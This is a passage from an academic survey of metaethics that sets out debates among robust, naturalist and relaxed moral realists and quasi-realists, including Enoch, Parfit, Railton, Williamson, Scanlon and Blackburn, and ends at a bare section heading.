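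Worsnip objects to the first premise. Enoch supports it with a general principle about basic methods of forming beliefs, such as perception. We can't show that these methods are reliable without relying on them, but Enoch thinks we may use them if a project that we can't rationally give up would have no chance of success without them. Worsnip grants this principle, which justifies inferring that the best explanation is true, because we have to make such inferences whenever we explain anything. The corresponding method for deliberation would be to infer that something exists because deliberation presupposes it. But nobody uses this method to choose a career. Philosophers use it only when they argue about metaethics, which people can rationally give up.

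Worsnip claims that Enoch has given no good reason to believe the first premise in the general form he needs, not that the premise is false. A simpler worry is that deliberation might require a false belief. Perhaps nobody can deliberate without assuming that she has a kind of free will that human beings lack.

Enoch's argument still has defenders. Lutz's *In Defense of Deliberative Indispensability* (2021) argues that existing criticisms miss the argument's core. Kelley, in *Zetetic Indispensability and Epistemic Justification*, starts from inquiry instead. She argues that creatures like us can't be successful inquirers without believing in robust normative facts, and she tries to avoid making the justification of beliefs depend too much on their usefulness. Even if some version succeeds, it establishes only that there are irreducible normative truths, not that any of them are moral. Enoch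 told Marshall that he has no separate positive argument for moral realism. He thinks only that people who accept both irreducible reasons and moral facts have little motive to understand the moral facts in any other way.

### The supervenience objection

If one embezzlement is wrong, an exact duplicate of it must be wrong too. Reductionists can explain this easily. Robust realists think that wrongness is a further kind of fact, distinct from the sum stolen, the method and the betrayal of trust, so they need to explain why it couldn't be absent when all of those are present.

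In *Ethical Non-naturalism and the Metaphysics of Supervenience*, McPherson turns this question into an argument against the view that ethical properties are distinct from all natural ones. Ethical properties supervene on natural ones, and people who hold this view have to treat the connection as brute, meaning that nothing explains it. McPherson relies on a milder version of the doctrine, associated with Hume, that there are no necessary connections between distinct things. On the milder version, a theory's commitment to *brute* connections of this kind counts against it.

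Most robust realists accept strong supervenience, which means that if an act is right in one possible world, any act with the same features is right in every possible world. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts this with a weaker kind, which requires only that acts in the same possible world that are otherwise alike are also morally alike. Unlike strong supervenience, the weaker kind would allow one possible world where the right act is always the one that maximises happiness and another where it is always the one that satisfies Kant's categorical imperative.

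Frank Jackson argues from strong supervenience to reduction. For every ethical word, some description, perhaps a very long one, applies to exactly the same things in every possible world, and Jackson thinks that two such expressions stand for one property. A common reply is that every triangle with equal sides must also have equal angles, but having equal sides and having equal angles seem to be different properties. McNaughton and Rawling, in *Descriptivism, Normativity and the Metaphysics of Reasons*, also think that Jackson's conception of properties is the wrong one for discussing normativity. The triangle example answers Jackson but not McPherson, because geometers can prove that equal sides require equal angles, and nobody has a comparable proof that agony must be bad.

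Shafer-Landau's explanation is that natural facts wholly make up each moral fact without being identical to it, much as many philosophers think physical facts make up mental ones. If an act's wrongness consists entirely in its cruelty, an equally cruel duplicate must also be wrong. But then we need to explain why cruelty makes up wrongness in every possible world, which is another necessary connection between distinct properties.

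Ingram (2016), in *Robustness in Moral Reality*, proposes that some moral norms are fundamental and depend on no contingent fact. A parking rule, by contrast, has authority only where some council has adopted it. On this view, nothing limits the authority of fundamental norms to certain possible worlds, so duplicate acts fall under the same norms wherever they occur. This explains why such norms would hold everywhere if they existed, but not why there is a norm against cruelty rather than one in favour of it.

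A more radical response is to give up strong supervenience. Kit Fine and Gideon Rosen have developed the idea of normative necessity, which resembles the necessity of laws of nature. Nothing can travel faster than light, given our laws, but perhaps the laws could have been different. If basic normative principles are like that, there is no absolutely necessary connection left to explain. But then there could be a world where agony feels exactly as it does here and is not bad. That is hard to believe, and Parfit could no longer give his reply to Hare, which depended on agony's being bad in every possible world.

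Robust realists can also accept that the connection is brute. Every theory leaves something unexplained, and it is not obvious that "agony is bad" is a worse place to stop than a basic law of physics. Vayrynen makes the modest claim that a theory that can't explain supervenience well is in one respect worse than its rivals. That seems fair, and it means the objection counts against robust realism without refuting it. Robust realists have to show that their view has advantages that outweigh this weakness.

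### Whether anyone can understand an irreducible ought

Some critics doubt that there is a definite idea here to argue about. Parfit thinks that any definition of "reason" would be circular, and that we can explain the word only by getting people to think thoughts that use the concept, such as his claim about agony.

The method of elimination, which David Chalmers describes in *Verbal Disputes* (2011), helps here. When two people may be arguing only about a word, they stop using it and see whether they still disagree about anything. People who disagree about whether O. J. Simpson was a murderer can drop "murderer" and still disagree about whether he slashed his ex-wife's neck with a knife, so their dispute was not only about a word. But if the dispute is about whether Pluto is a planet, they may find nothing left to disagree about once they drop "planet".

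Chalmers applies the test to a Kantian and a consequentialist who disagree about which acts are right. Without the word "right", they can still say that they disagree about what people *ought* to do. But "ought" means nearly the same thing, so it must be removed too. Without any moral words, they may agree about everything they can still say. In most disputes, that would suggest that they disagreed only about words. Chalmers thinks that here they probably still disagree but lack the words to say how, because "ought" expresses a bedrock concept, meaning that disputes about it can't be restated in more basic terms. He thinks that "conscious" and "exist" may express bedrock concepts too, but warns that people can only rarely defend a dispute by claiming that its concept is bedrock. For example, if two people know everything else about an object and still disagree about whether it is a car, their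 dispute is about the word "car".

The same thing happens to Parfit and a subjectivist who disagree about the pill. Without the word "reason", they can agree that the man will be in agony, that he doesn't care and that he still wouldn't care after careful thought. Parfit would then say that they had reached bedrock. But Chalmers's method can't confirm this. If two people can't state their disagreement without the disputed word, they may have reached bedrock or their dispute may have been only verbal, and Chalmers says that we have to tell these cases apart by other means. Even if the dispute is more than verbal, it might not be about an irreducible fact. An expressivist could say that the two still disagree about what to do if they are ever in the man's position.

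Lukas Gloor, an anti-realist, argues that a few examples are not enough to fix the concept of an irreducible reason. If we know nothing about what irreducible reasons attach to, then for all we know we have one to clap our hands three times every Friday, and the concept is useless. If they attach only to what everyone already finds self-evident, such as avoiding agony, then believing in them would not change how anyone lives. To be useful, the concept must also apply in controversial cases, such as abortion. But people who learn a word from examples can extend it in different ways. A child who has only met games with a single winner may form a different concept of a game from a child who has played cooperative ones, and no further fact makes either concept the correct one.

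A chemical formula is different, because chemistry settles what it applies to. Someone who knew only a little chemistry could use "H2O" to sort ice and steam from dry ice. Gloor thinks that realists need something to settle what "ought" applies to, and that only a substantive theory of what we ought to do could settle it. He compares the obvious normative truths to rocks seen through cloud, which may or may not be parts of one mountain.

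One of his critics replied that the concept can have more or less support. An ancient Egyptian surveyor with practical methods for measuring land but no notion of proof could reasonably have suspected that there were mathematical facts, because his methods kept giving the same answers. He would have been less confident than a modern mathematician, but not confused. For ethics, the critic points to Parfit's argument that the best versions of Kantian, contractualist and consequentialist ethics lead to the same principles. If that is even roughly right, it gives the concept partial support, and more than a few unconnected pieces of evidence would.

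The surveyor shows that a person can have a usable concept before he has a theory of its subject, so Gloor asks for too much. But convergence doesn't settle what the concept refers to. People with similar desires and upbringings might also converge, and a naturalist or a constructivist would welcome convergence as much as Parfit would. Better evidence of convergence also wouldn't explain how "ought" could come to refer to irreducible normative facts. People could talk about water before anyone knew its chemistry because they drank it and washed in it. Irreducible normative facts, as Enoch conceives them, cause nothing, so our use of "ought" can't have come to refer to them in that way. McPherson uses "semantic access" for the general problem of explaining how our use of a word enables us to talk about a particular feature of the world. According to Lenman, Enoch relies here on the same sort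 of pre-established harmony between our minds and the normative truths that he uses against the evolutionary challenge to moral knowledge. Parfit's examples do seem to convey what an irreducible reason is supposed to do, but it is much less clear whether they pick out one particular relation for the word to stand for.

### The seven answers

Enoch explicitly answers the first six questions. He holds that normative claims are truth-apt, that some positive ones are true, and that normative properties, in a full metaphysical sense, make them true. He also holds that these truths are attitude-independent and irreducible, and that they have authority over people regardless of what those people want. Shafer-Landau gives the same answers about morality, while Parfit differs on question 3.

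The "yes" to question 7 has the least argument behind it. Björnsson and Francén Olinder, in *Enoch's Defense of Robust Meta-Ethical Realism*, describe the truths Enoch believes in as "absolute" as well as objective, and Enoch's talk of finding the right choice suggests that he takes uniqueness for granted. But Moore's argument, if it worked for reasons, might work equally well for nearsons, and there could be irreducible facts about both. Clarke-Doane (2026), in *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual*, raises a similar problem for Timothy Williamson, whose 2025 book defends another form of realism without reduction. Two communities could take different words as basic and each speak truly in its own terms, because there are enough properties for both sets of words to describe. A robust realist has to explain what would make one community's terms privileged.

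## Naturalist realism

Robust realists have trouble explaining why normative facts can't vary unless natural facts do, and how our words could refer to facts that cause nothing. Naturalist realists try to avoid both problems by claiming that normative facts are part of the natural world, along with facts about chemistry, health and psychology. If an act's wrongness is one of its natural features, an exact duplicate of the act must also be wrong. People could also have learned to use "wrong" by dealing with wrong acts, much as they learned to use "water" by drinking water. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Naturalism* explains, values are not separate from ordinary facts on this view, so we can learn about them in broadly empirical ways. Naturalist realists agree with Enoch that normative facts don't depend on what anyone thinks of them.

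### What "good" refers to

*How to Be a Moral Realist* (Boyd 1988) starts from scientific realism, the view that scientific theories describe real phenomena and that ordinary scientific methods are a reliable way to learn about them. Boyd defends a similar view of ethics, known as Cornell realism because he, Brink and Sturgeon all worked or studied at Cornell.

On Boyd's theory, as McPherson summarises it, a word refers to a natural kind if causal mechanisms tend over time to make people apply the word to roughly the members of that kind. The kind then "causally regulates" the word. Suppose a town thinks beating children is good, but beaten children grow up miserable and violent. If people notice this and gradually stop calling the practice good, a natural property has influenced how they use the word. The same process would explain how they know about goodness.

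Boyd thinks the property regulating "good" is a cluster of things that meet important human needs, such as health, friendship and control over one's own life. They form a cluster because having some of them tends to help people get and keep the others. Adams (2003) explains in *Anticonsequentialism and Transcendence* that Boyd considers the causal roles of ethical properties too complex for reductive definitions, partly because those roles include relations to other ethical properties. Boyd can therefore agree with Moore that every definition of "good" in other terms fails, and still hold that goodness is natural.

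Other naturalists identify different properties. *Against and For Ethical Naturalism* (Brogaard and Slote, 2022) rejects Cornell realism but holds that an act is wrong when it shows that the agent lacks empathy. Lacking empathy is a natural property, though the paper holds that we can know without observation that it is what makes acts wrong.

*Necessarily Coextensive Predicates and Reduction* sets out Frank Jackson's argument in two steps. Jackson first argues from the supervenience of the moral on the descriptive that every moral property is some descriptive property. He then offers a method for finding out which one. Working with Philip Pettit, he begins with what ordinary people believe about morality. Some of these beliefs connect situations with moral verdicts (torturing someone for fun is wrong). Others connect moral notions with one another (if an act is wrong, you ought not to do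 it) or verdicts with motives (people who think an act wrong are usually reluctant to do it). Together these beliefs make up a "folk theory", which becomes "mature" once people have reflected on it and removed its mistakes and conflicts.

We can then write the mature theory as one long sentence, T(right, wrong, good, …), and replace each moral word with a variable to get T(x₁, x₂, x₃, …). Rightness is whatever property we assign to x₁ when we assign properties to all the variables so that the sentence is true, or as nearly true as possible. Since the property assigned to each variable depends on those assigned to the others, the correct account of rightness could surprise people who have used the word all their lives.

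Jackson's method requires people's folk theories to converge as they mature. Schroeter and Schroeter, in *Metasemantics and Metaethics*, point out that two people can both understand "right" while disagreeing about any particular use of it and any general test for it. If their theories would still differ after ideal reflection, Jackson seems committed to saying that they were talking about different properties all along.

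### What is good for a person

*Moral Realism* (Railton 1986) begins with what is good for a particular person and turns to morality later. In Railton's example, a traveller called Lonnie feels miserable and craves milk. He is dehydrated without knowing it, and milk would make him worse. Railton imagines Lonnie-Plus, who is Lonnie with complete information about himself and his situation, unlimited imagination and no faults of reasoning. We ask Lonnie-Plus what he would want himself to want if he were in Lonnie's place, and he chooses clear liquids, so clear liquids are good for Lonnie and milk isn't.

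Railton's view resembles Michael Smith's subjectivism, except that Railton thinks Lonnie-Plus's wants only indicate what is good for Lonnie. Clear liquids are good for Lonnie because of facts about his body, tastes and surroundings, and these same facts lead Lonnie-Plus to choose the liquids. Railton compares this to radioactive decay. If the laws of physics give an event a one-fifth probability, an ideally informed physicist will be one-fifth confident that it will happen, but her confidence doesn't explain the probability.

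Facts about what is good for people can then explain what happens to them. Tad, another dehydrated traveller, wants clear liquids, drinks them and perks up, while Lonnie stays listless. Tad does better because his wants match his interests, whether or not he knows it. Railton argues that experiences like these tend to bring people's wants closer to what is good for them.

The account has more trouble with the man and the pill. Parfit stipulates that this man wouldn't care about next month's agony even after thinking it through with full information. If his idealised self wouldn't care on his behalf, Railton has no grounds for saying that taking the pill today is good for him. Railton expects idealised wants to match people's physical and psychological well-being closely, so perhaps no real person is like this, but Parfit's objection requires only that such a person is possible.

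Railton extends his account of a person's good to morality by making it impartial. Roughly, an act is right if someone who had full and vivid information and gave equal weight to the interests of everyone affected would rationally approve of it. He argues that rightness in this sense also helps to explain events. A society that discounts one group's interests has a potential for unrest even if everyone in it, including that group, believes it is just. Morale may fall and authority weaken before anyone calls the society unjust, and this helps to explain why people eventually do. His examples include rebellions against feudalism and campaigns for the vote, in which excluded groups demanded more weight for their interests.

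Railton admits that this is a sketch and that some mechanisms work in the opposite direction. A sceptic could also accept all of it and say that the neglect of people's interests causes the unrest, and that calling the neglect wrong adds nothing to the explanation. Railton has to answer that the wrongness *consists* in the neglect. The history therefore supports his theory only if his account of rightness is already plausible.

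### Morality without authority

Railton is a realist about value, but he denies that morality binds everyone regardless of what they want. He accepts an instrumental view of reasons, on which people have reason to do what serves their ends. He illustrates the consequence with Hume's Sensible Knave, who breaks his word and steals whenever it suits him. The Knave believes in justice as firmly as he believes in wealth. He can tell just institutions from those that merely look just, and he admits his own attitude is unjust. Then he asks, "But what is that to me?" Railton thinks a person can ask this and still fully understand what justice is.

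On Railton's view, Knave still has moral duties, because being subject to a requirement is different from having a reason to comply with it. Railton compares morality to logic. Suppose a man has mixed up two people he used to know, and so has contradictory beliefs about one of them that will never affect anything he does. Logic forbids the contradiction, but he may have no reason to look for it. Similarly, Railton thinks it could be true that someone morally ought to be more generous even if generosity would serve none of his ends and would not be good for him. The rules of etiquette also apply to the rude guest in Foot's example even if he has no reason to follow them.

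Railton doubts that this makes morality less important. He asks how many of us would value it more if someone proved that moral conduct advanced even the most repugnant person's ends. Probably few would, but this doesn't answer the robust realist, who wants Knave to have a reason that doesn't depend on his ends. Railton doesn't think such reasons exist. He would rather change society so that moral conduct more often serves the ends people actually have.

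### Realism on the cheap

Timothy Williamson thinks that realism about value needs much less argument. Williamson (2025), in *Good as Usual*, brings together and expands his work on the subject, and argues that norms and values are similar to other features of reality. He gives the main reasoning in *Moral Anti-Exceptionalism* (2021). "Four good nurses helped" contains a number word, an evaluative word and a descriptive word, and a single theory of meaning must cover all three. On the kind of theory he favours, every predicate stands for a property, however complex the predicate is. In symbols, for any condition B(x):

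□∃Q□∀x(Qx ↔ B(x))

This means that, necessarily, there is a property Q that belongs in every possible world to exactly the things that satisfy the condition. So "wrong" automatically stands for a property, just as "made on a Tuesday" does. It doesn't follow that anything is wrong, since "haunted" also stands for a property and no house has it. Williamson needs a further argument against people who think that nothing has moral properties.

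Williamson also holds that if two predicates must apply to exactly the same things, they stand for the same property, an assumption Jackson shares. To objections like the one about triangles, he replies that such predicates differ only in how we think with them. "Furze" and "gorse" name the same plant, but someone who learned the two words at different times of year might not realise it. In the same way, if torturing children for fun is necessarily wrong, then torturing children for fun and *wrongly* torturing children for fun are the same property.

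Jackson concludes that moral properties are descriptive, but Williamson does not, so he counts as an opponent of reduction. He argues that if a normative phrase and a non-normative phrase pick out the same property, this no more shows that the property is really non-normative than that it is really normative. He locates the difference between the normative and the non-normative in our language and thought, so his realism is neutral between naturalism and non-naturalism.

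The theory treats all necessary truths as one fact, so if torturing for fun is necessarily wrong, its being wrong is the same fact as 7's being prime. Williamson calls this "strange, but true". Philosophers who find it too strange can adopt a theory that distinguishes facts more finely, on which the wrongness of torturing for fun might be a separate fact. Williamson thinks that such theories add a great deal of complexity and explain little more.

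### Moral Twin Earth

In the early 1990s, Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons argued that theories like Boyd's misdescribe moral disagreement. They adapted Putnam's thought experiment about Twin Earth, a planet where the clear liquid in the lakes and taps is a chemical called XYZ instead of H2O. It seems plausible that "water" refers to H2O on Earth and to XYZ on Twin Earth. If I say that my glass is full of water and my twin says that it isn't, we don't disagree, because we mean different liquids by "water".

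On Moral Twin Earth, people use "good" as we do, to decide how to act and to criticise one another, but a different property regulates the word. Suppose on Earth the property is maximising happiness, while on Moral Twin Earth it is maximising happiness within absolute limits, such as never breaking a promise. An Earthling says that breaking a certain promise to make people happier would be good, and a Twin says it would not. On Boyd's theory, they are talking about different properties and may both be right. But they seem to disagree, so Horgan and Timmons conclude that the theory is false. They use the same argument against Jackson, supposing that slightly different properties best fit the two planets' folk theories.

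McPherson reviews several replies. David Copp and David Merli suggest that even if the two words differ in meaning, the speakers can disagree about what to do. This seems right, since they would have something to argue about if they had to decide together whether to break the promise. But McPherson warns that this reply may concede too much to non-cognitivists, who think that moral disagreement is always just disagreement about what to do.

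Merli also asks us to imagine both planets after they have finished all moral inquiry. Each thinks it has decisive answers to the other's arguments, and neither can persuade the other. Merli thinks that we might then doubt whether they are talking about the same subject. McPherson replies that effective propaganda could also end inquiry, and that the people it misled could still share a subject with us. If "finished" means that inquiry has reached its ideal conclusion, the planets may disagree about what counts as ideal, and the same doubt arises about whether they share a subject when they use that word.

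In *Quasi-Realism for Realists*, Streumer (2025) proposes a reply that copies the expressivists. He thinks a naturalist can hold that when we say at least one side in a moral disagreement must be mistaken, we are ascribing another natural property, which concerns our own disapproval of people reacting in opposite ways to the same facts. But he also suggests that this makes the remaining difference between reductive realism and expressivism unimportant, a conclusion many realists would not welcome.

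Moral Twin Earth is a strong objection to these theories of what moral words refer to. It doesn't show that the properties the theories describe are unreal or depend on attitudes. If Miller is right that realism doesn't depend on any claim about moral language, a naturalist could concede the objection and remain a realist.

### Street's two communities

Sharon Street uses a similar case to argue that such views are not realist. One community's attitudes make its word "good" stand for a natural property N, and another community's attitudes make the same word stand for N*. Each community keeps its own meaning of "good" when discussing what would be true if its attitudes were different, so the first community can truly say that N would be the good even if everyone preferred N*. Street objects that neither community can properly accuse the other of a mistake, because no standard independent of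 both sets of attitudes makes one sense of "good" better than the other.

Williamson replies that Street defined realism as the view that some evaluative truths hold independently of our evaluative attitudes, and that both communities may be stating such truths. Their attitudes determine what their sentences mean, but not whether the claims those sentences express are true. If we swapped the meanings of "2" and "3", the sentence "E = mc²" would become false, but the physics would not change. Street's complaint would also apply to "water" on Earth and Twin Earth, and nobody concludes from this that chemistry depends on us. Clarke-Doane notes that Boyd made much the same point in 1988.

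Williamson adds that many evaluations are "parochial", meaning that they concern properties of merely local interest. For example, if a leopard catches an impala, that is good for the leopard and bad for the impala. Both evaluations are true, and they don't conflict. What nourishes or harms an animal also doesn't depend on what anyone thinks.

This seems to answer the question of attitude-independence completely. But Street's complaint also raises the question of uniqueness, because there could be two sets of attitude-independent truths, with neither privileged. Williamson observes that one community's distinction might be more natural, meaning that it marks a deeper division in the world. It is not obvious why that should matter to people deciding how to live, and Clarke-Doane argues that knowing the truths would not settle what to do. A naturalist could instead hope that everyone who reflected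 well enough would agree about what is valuable (one version of this hope is called One Compelling Axiology).

### Whether natural facts could be normative

Parfit objects to all these theories in *On What Matters*, arguing that natural and normative facts are too different for any fact to be both. He thinks we can see without investigation that the fact that an act would best fulfil someone's informed desires couldn't be the fact that that person ought to do it, just as we can see that a river couldn't be a sonnet.

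Naturalists can reply that we know why no river is a sonnet, since sonnets consist of words and rivers consist of water. Parfit has no comparable account of what a reason is, so he relies on how different the natural and normative facts seem. But they would also seem different if they were one fact that we thought of using two very different concepts, one for describing people and another for deciding what to do. Williamson's view that normativity belongs to language and thought leads to a similar reply.

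Parfit also argues that naturalism makes moral claims trivial. If being right just is maximising happiness, then the claim that maximising happiness is right seems to state only that maximising happiness maximises happiness. Several philosophers answer him in a collection edited by Peter Singer. According to its review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Parfit directs this charge even at naturalists who deny that the two phrases have the same meaning, because he thinks a moral claim is substantive only if it ascribes an irreducibly normative property. But naturalists deny this, so he can't use it as a premise against them. Jackson can say that the moral claim tells us which property plays the role of rightness in the mature folk theory, which nobody could learn from the trivial claim.

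The objection that natural facts are of the wrong kind is stronger if "normative" already implies authority. Then the fact that justice serves everyone's interests is not normative for Knave, who can acknowledge it and carry on stealing. But then Parfit is objecting that natural facts lack authority, and a fact can be independent of attitudes without having authority. The fact that a plant will poison an impala doesn't depend on what anyone wants, but it gives no reason to a person who doesn't care about impalas. Independence doesn't require irreducibility either. If goodness is the cluster that Boyd describes, it is as natural as health and would not change if everyone started to despise it. A naturalist who gives up authority can still say that Knave is unjust, but not that he has a reason to stop.

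### The seven answers

Boyd, Jackson, Railton and Williamson all answer "yes" to the first four questions. On question 3, Boyd and Railton mean properties that help explain what happens, while Williamson needs only the property that comes with any predicate. Railton's "yes" to question 4 is weaker than the others' because, on his view, people's tastes help determine what is good for them.

Jackson answers "no" to question 5, and Railton thinks moral properties *may* be reducible. Boyd's answer is less clear, because he takes moral properties to be natural but doubts that we can define them in other terms. Williamson rejects reduction. But if an irreducible fact is one that is not identical to any fact that can be stated in non-normative terms, he too must answer "no", at least about necessary truths such as the wrongness of torture.

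Railton answers "no" to question 6, and neither Boyd's realism nor Williamson's requires a "yes". Jackson's answer depends on the mature folk theory. If people would still insist after reflection that morality gives everyone reasons regardless of what they want, but no natural property does that, Jackson must either settle for the property that comes closest or conclude that nothing is right or wrong.

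None of the four has established that the answer to question 7 is "yes". Jackson would need folk theories to converge to establish this. Railton offers general criteria for judging any society's norms, but he doesn't show that no rival criteria are equally good. Boyd and Williamson allow that two communities could state different sets of independent truths.

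## Relaxed realism and quasi-realism

Enoch and Railton disagree about what normative properties are, but both think that normative claims are true because things have such properties. Relaxed realists and quasi-realists want to accept normative truths without any weighty theory of normative properties. Relaxed realists, whom others call quietists, think that irreducible normative truths need no such theory. Quasi-realists are expressivists who try to show that they are entitled to talk of normative truth, fact and knowledge. Both can say that the man in Parfit's example has a reason to take the pill, and that he would have that reason whatever anyone thought.

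### Scanlon's domains

Scanlon's *Being Realistic about Reasons* (2014) is the best-known defence of relaxed realism. According to the review in The New York Review of Books, Scanlon wants to refute the common assumption that we can show that numbers or wrongness are real only by a standard from outside mathematics or morality. People who make this assumption also think that the natural sciences meet this standard, so they look for moral things that resemble the things scientists study, and find none.

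Scanlon denies that there is any such general standard. He divides our claims into domains, including science, mathematics and the normative, each with its own concepts and its own standards for reaching conclusions. "Is there an even prime number?" is a question about existence, but a mathematician can answer it by pointing to 2, without also checking whether 2 is part of the fabric of the universe. In the same way, we find out whether the man has a reason to take the pill by thinking well about reasons. Scanlon also requires that claims in one domain not conflict with claims in another. Talk of witches fails because it implies that spells cause illnesses, and we know from science that they don't. The claim about the pill makes no prediction that could conflict with science.

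Enoch and McPherson object in *What do you mean "This isn't the question"?* that Scanlon's notion of a domain is unclear. If every concept has its own domain, there is an apple domain and an orange domain, and the notion explains nothing. If there is only one domain, Scanlon agrees with his opponents. He can't distinguish domains by the kinds of things in them, because he would first need an account of those things.

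They also imagine magical elves in a part of the universe that is causally cut off from ours. Someone could lay down consistent standards for talking about these elves, and nothing said about them would conflict with science. Scanlon's rule then seems to imply that the elves exist. A relaxed realist could reply that they exist only in a sense that nobody needs to care about, whereas we have every reason to care about reasons. But this reply won't persuade anyone who doubts that there are reasons, since it assumes that there are. In *Normative realism and ontology*, Scanlon (2017) responded to these criticisms by clarifying his account of domains. The elves still seem to be a serious difficulty for that account as a general theory of what exists.

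### Truth without ontology

Parfit's version doesn't depend on domains. He holds that some claims about reasons are irreducibly normative and true in the strongest sense, but that their truth has no implications about what exists, either in space and time or in some other part of reality. He thinks mathematical truths are similar.

Critics suspect Parfit of ontological cheating, which is accepting a truth while refusing to accept anything that could make it true. Akhlaghi-Ghaffarokh (2021), in *Anything but Quiet*, develops Parfit's view using theories of truthmaking and finds that it faces a dilemma. He then suggests that the view could become "normative trivialism", modelled on the view that mathematical truths such as 2 + 2 = 4 require nothing of the world because they would hold however the world was. Parfit already thinks that agony is bad in every possible world, so he could say that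 this truth requires nothing of the world either. He would then not need to find anything that makes it true, but trivialism wouldn't explain why "agony is bad" is a necessary truth and "agony is good" a necessary falsehood.

Hilary Putnam took another route in *Ethics without Ontology* (2004), where he argued for "objectivity without objects". For example, the claim that if all whales are mammals, then anything that isn't a mammal isn't a whale is true whatever we think, but few people would say that it describes an object other than whales and other animals. Putnam thought that ethical claims could be objective in the same way. He is only partly an ally of Parfit, though. Finlay compares Putnam's view to musical chairs, in which correct play makes someone the winner, while Parfit thinks that the man had a reason to take the pill before anyone reasoned about it.

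### Whether objectivity is a moral question

Ronald Dworkin and Matthew Kramer hold that claims about the objectivity of morality are themselves moral claims. On their view, "Cruelty would be wrong whatever anyone thought" is a moral judgement about cruelty in a world where people approved of it, not a claim about the metaphysics of wrongness. We argue for it by pointing out that the victims would suffer just as much in that world. Someone who denies it seems to be saying that cruelty would be acceptable if enough people liked it, which is itself a bad moral opinion. Kramer concludes that "there is no fundamental divide between the meta-ethical and the ethical". Dworkin mocked the metaphysical reading by describing a "moral field" through which moral facts would act on us.

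In *Metasemantics, Moral Realism and Moral Doctrines*, Tiefensee distinguishes the thesis that morality is objective from the thesis that claims about morality's objectivity are moral claims. She accepts that the first may be a moral claim, but the second isn't, because it depends on minimalism about truth and fact. "It is a fact that cruelty is wrong" is a moral claim if it means only that cruelty is wrong, but not if it also describes what the world contains, and we can't decide between these readings by doing ethics.

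Tiefensee argues that people like Kramer therefore need a theory of how moral words get their meaning, and that it can't start from moral properties that the words represent. Expressivism is the best-known theory of this kind. Kramer accepts that expressivism would complement his view, and has said that quasi-realism simply is his kind of moral realism. Tiefensee's argument is more awkward for Parfit and Scanlon, who reject expressivism. If Tiefensee is right, they need another theory of this kind, and it isn't clear what it would be.

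### Reasons and schmeasons

In *Against Quietist Normative Realism*, McPherson argues that relaxed realists can't explain authority. He imagines a game called schmess, which is the same as chess except that knights may move diagonally. He then invents *schmeasons*. A person has a schmeason to do something to the extent that it will increase net suffering in the world. If poking Artemis with a stick would hurt her, we have a reason not to poke her and a schmeason to do it.

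Schmeasons have the features of reasons that Scanlon set out to account for: there are truths about them, people can be mistaken about those truths, and the truths don't depend on what anyone thinks. But schmeasons lack the authority that reasons have. Relaxed realists can't explain this difference by saying that reasons have a special metaphysical property, because that is the kind of theory they want to avoid. Saying that it is a mistake to go by schmeasons doesn't explain it either. It is a mistake by the standard of reasons, but playing schmess is also a mistake by the rules of chess, and chess doesn't have that authority.

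McPherson doesn't think Scanlon can dismiss this. Scanlon rejects the theory that reasons are second-order desires (desires about one's own desires) partly because he can't see how a desire could gain authority merely by having another desire as its object. So others can demand an explanation of authority from him too.

In McPherson's second argument, Hades, the god of the underworld, is briefly in a terrible mood and hates exactly the considerations that are in fact reasons. Someone might propose that to be a reason just is to be something that Hades hated at that moment. This theory gives the right verdict in every case, but what Hades happens to hate obviously has no authority. McPherson concludes that even a complete list of correct verdicts can't explain authority, and that we also need an account of what it is to be a reason.

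Sepielli (2021), in *Quietism and Counter-Normativity*, replies for the relaxed realist by distinguishing thick concepts from thin ones. "Cruel" is thick because a person who didn't connect it with causing suffering wouldn't understand the word. A completely thin concept has no such connection with any particular description of the world, though it may still be tied to motives and to other evaluative concepts. Suppose first that "reason" and "schmeason" are both completely thin, and that the people who use "schmeason" let it guide their actions just as we let "reason" guide ours. Then we can discover what we have schmeason to do only by thinking about ethics. If we do that well, Sepielli argues, we will conclude that we have schmeason *not* to hurt Artemis. People who say otherwise are misapplying their own word, so reasons and schmeasons never conflict.

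If "schmeason" is thicker than "reason", the two can conflict, but Sepielli argues that "reason" has more authority because it is the thinner concept. McPherson's definition mentions suffering, so it appears to make "schmeason" thick. The same goes for nearsons, since their definition mentions what will happen after today. Sepielli admits that he would have no answer if "reason" and "schmeason" were equally thick, but he finds it implausible that they are.

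Sepielli's treatment of the completely thin case is persuasive, and about as good as anything Enoch can offer, since Enoch's answer to a similar example is mainly that counter-reasons don't exist. The other case is harder. A man who knows he has no nearson to take the pill can plausibly still ask whether to take it, but we need an argument that the concept of a reason gets its authority from its thinness. Sepielli has developed a theory of authority to supply one. But by his own principles, that theory can support an ethical conclusion only if it appeals to considerations that matter ethically, and McPherson wanted an explanation that didn't presuppose the ethical standpoint.

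### Starting from attitudes and plans

Simon Blackburn and Allan Gibbard have the theory of meaning that Parfit and Scanlon lack. As Golub summarizes their expressivism in *Expressivism and realist explanations*, people developed normative words to convey and stabilize their attitudes, which helps them coordinate what they do, and not to track normative facts. On their view, normative sentences have their meanings because they express such attitudes. Blackburn usually speaks of approval and disapproval, while Gibbard, in *Thinking How to Live* (2003), speaks of plans. On Gibbard's theory, to think that the man ought to take the pill is roughly to plan to take it if one is ever in his position. This explains why people are usually motivated by their normative judgements, without requiring any contact with normative facts.

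Ayer's cruder version of expressivism, on which moral claims are neither true nor false, doesn't fit the way people talk, since "it's true that embezzlement is wrong" is good English. Blackburn and Gibbard avoid this problem by adopting minimalism about truth, which lets an expressivist who disapproves of embezzlement say the same thing. Minimalists still find the word "true" useful because it lets someone say "Everything Kant said is true" without repeating everything he said.

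Blackburn's account of claims about independence agrees with Dworkin's and Kramer's. He disapproves of genocide even in an imagined world where everyone, himself included, approves of it, and he disapproves of the people in that world who approve. He expresses this disapproval when he says that genocide would be wrong whatever anyone thought. If asked what makes cruelty abhorrent, he mentions "all those hideous things" about it that cause the offence, not the fact that it offends us. Someone might want to ask, from outside ethics altogether, whether values as such depend on our sentiments. Blackburn thinks that we can answer only by taking examples, such as unmotivated cruelty, and that the answer is then plainly no.

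This doesn't mean that expressivism proves there are normative facts. Köhler (2021), in *How to Have Your Quasi-Cake and Quasi-Eat It Too*, points out that quasi-realists have two tasks, which people often confuse. They have to show that an expressivist can make sense of a sentence such as "There are moral facts", and they have to show that the sentence is true. Köhler suggests reading the sentence as an endless list of alternatives: eating meat is wrong, or lying is wrong, or keeping promises is right, and so on. To find out whether any item on the list is true, we have to do ethics. Blackburn's theory of meaning allows him to say that there are moral facts, but he says it because of his moral opinions.

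### An inference about embezzlement

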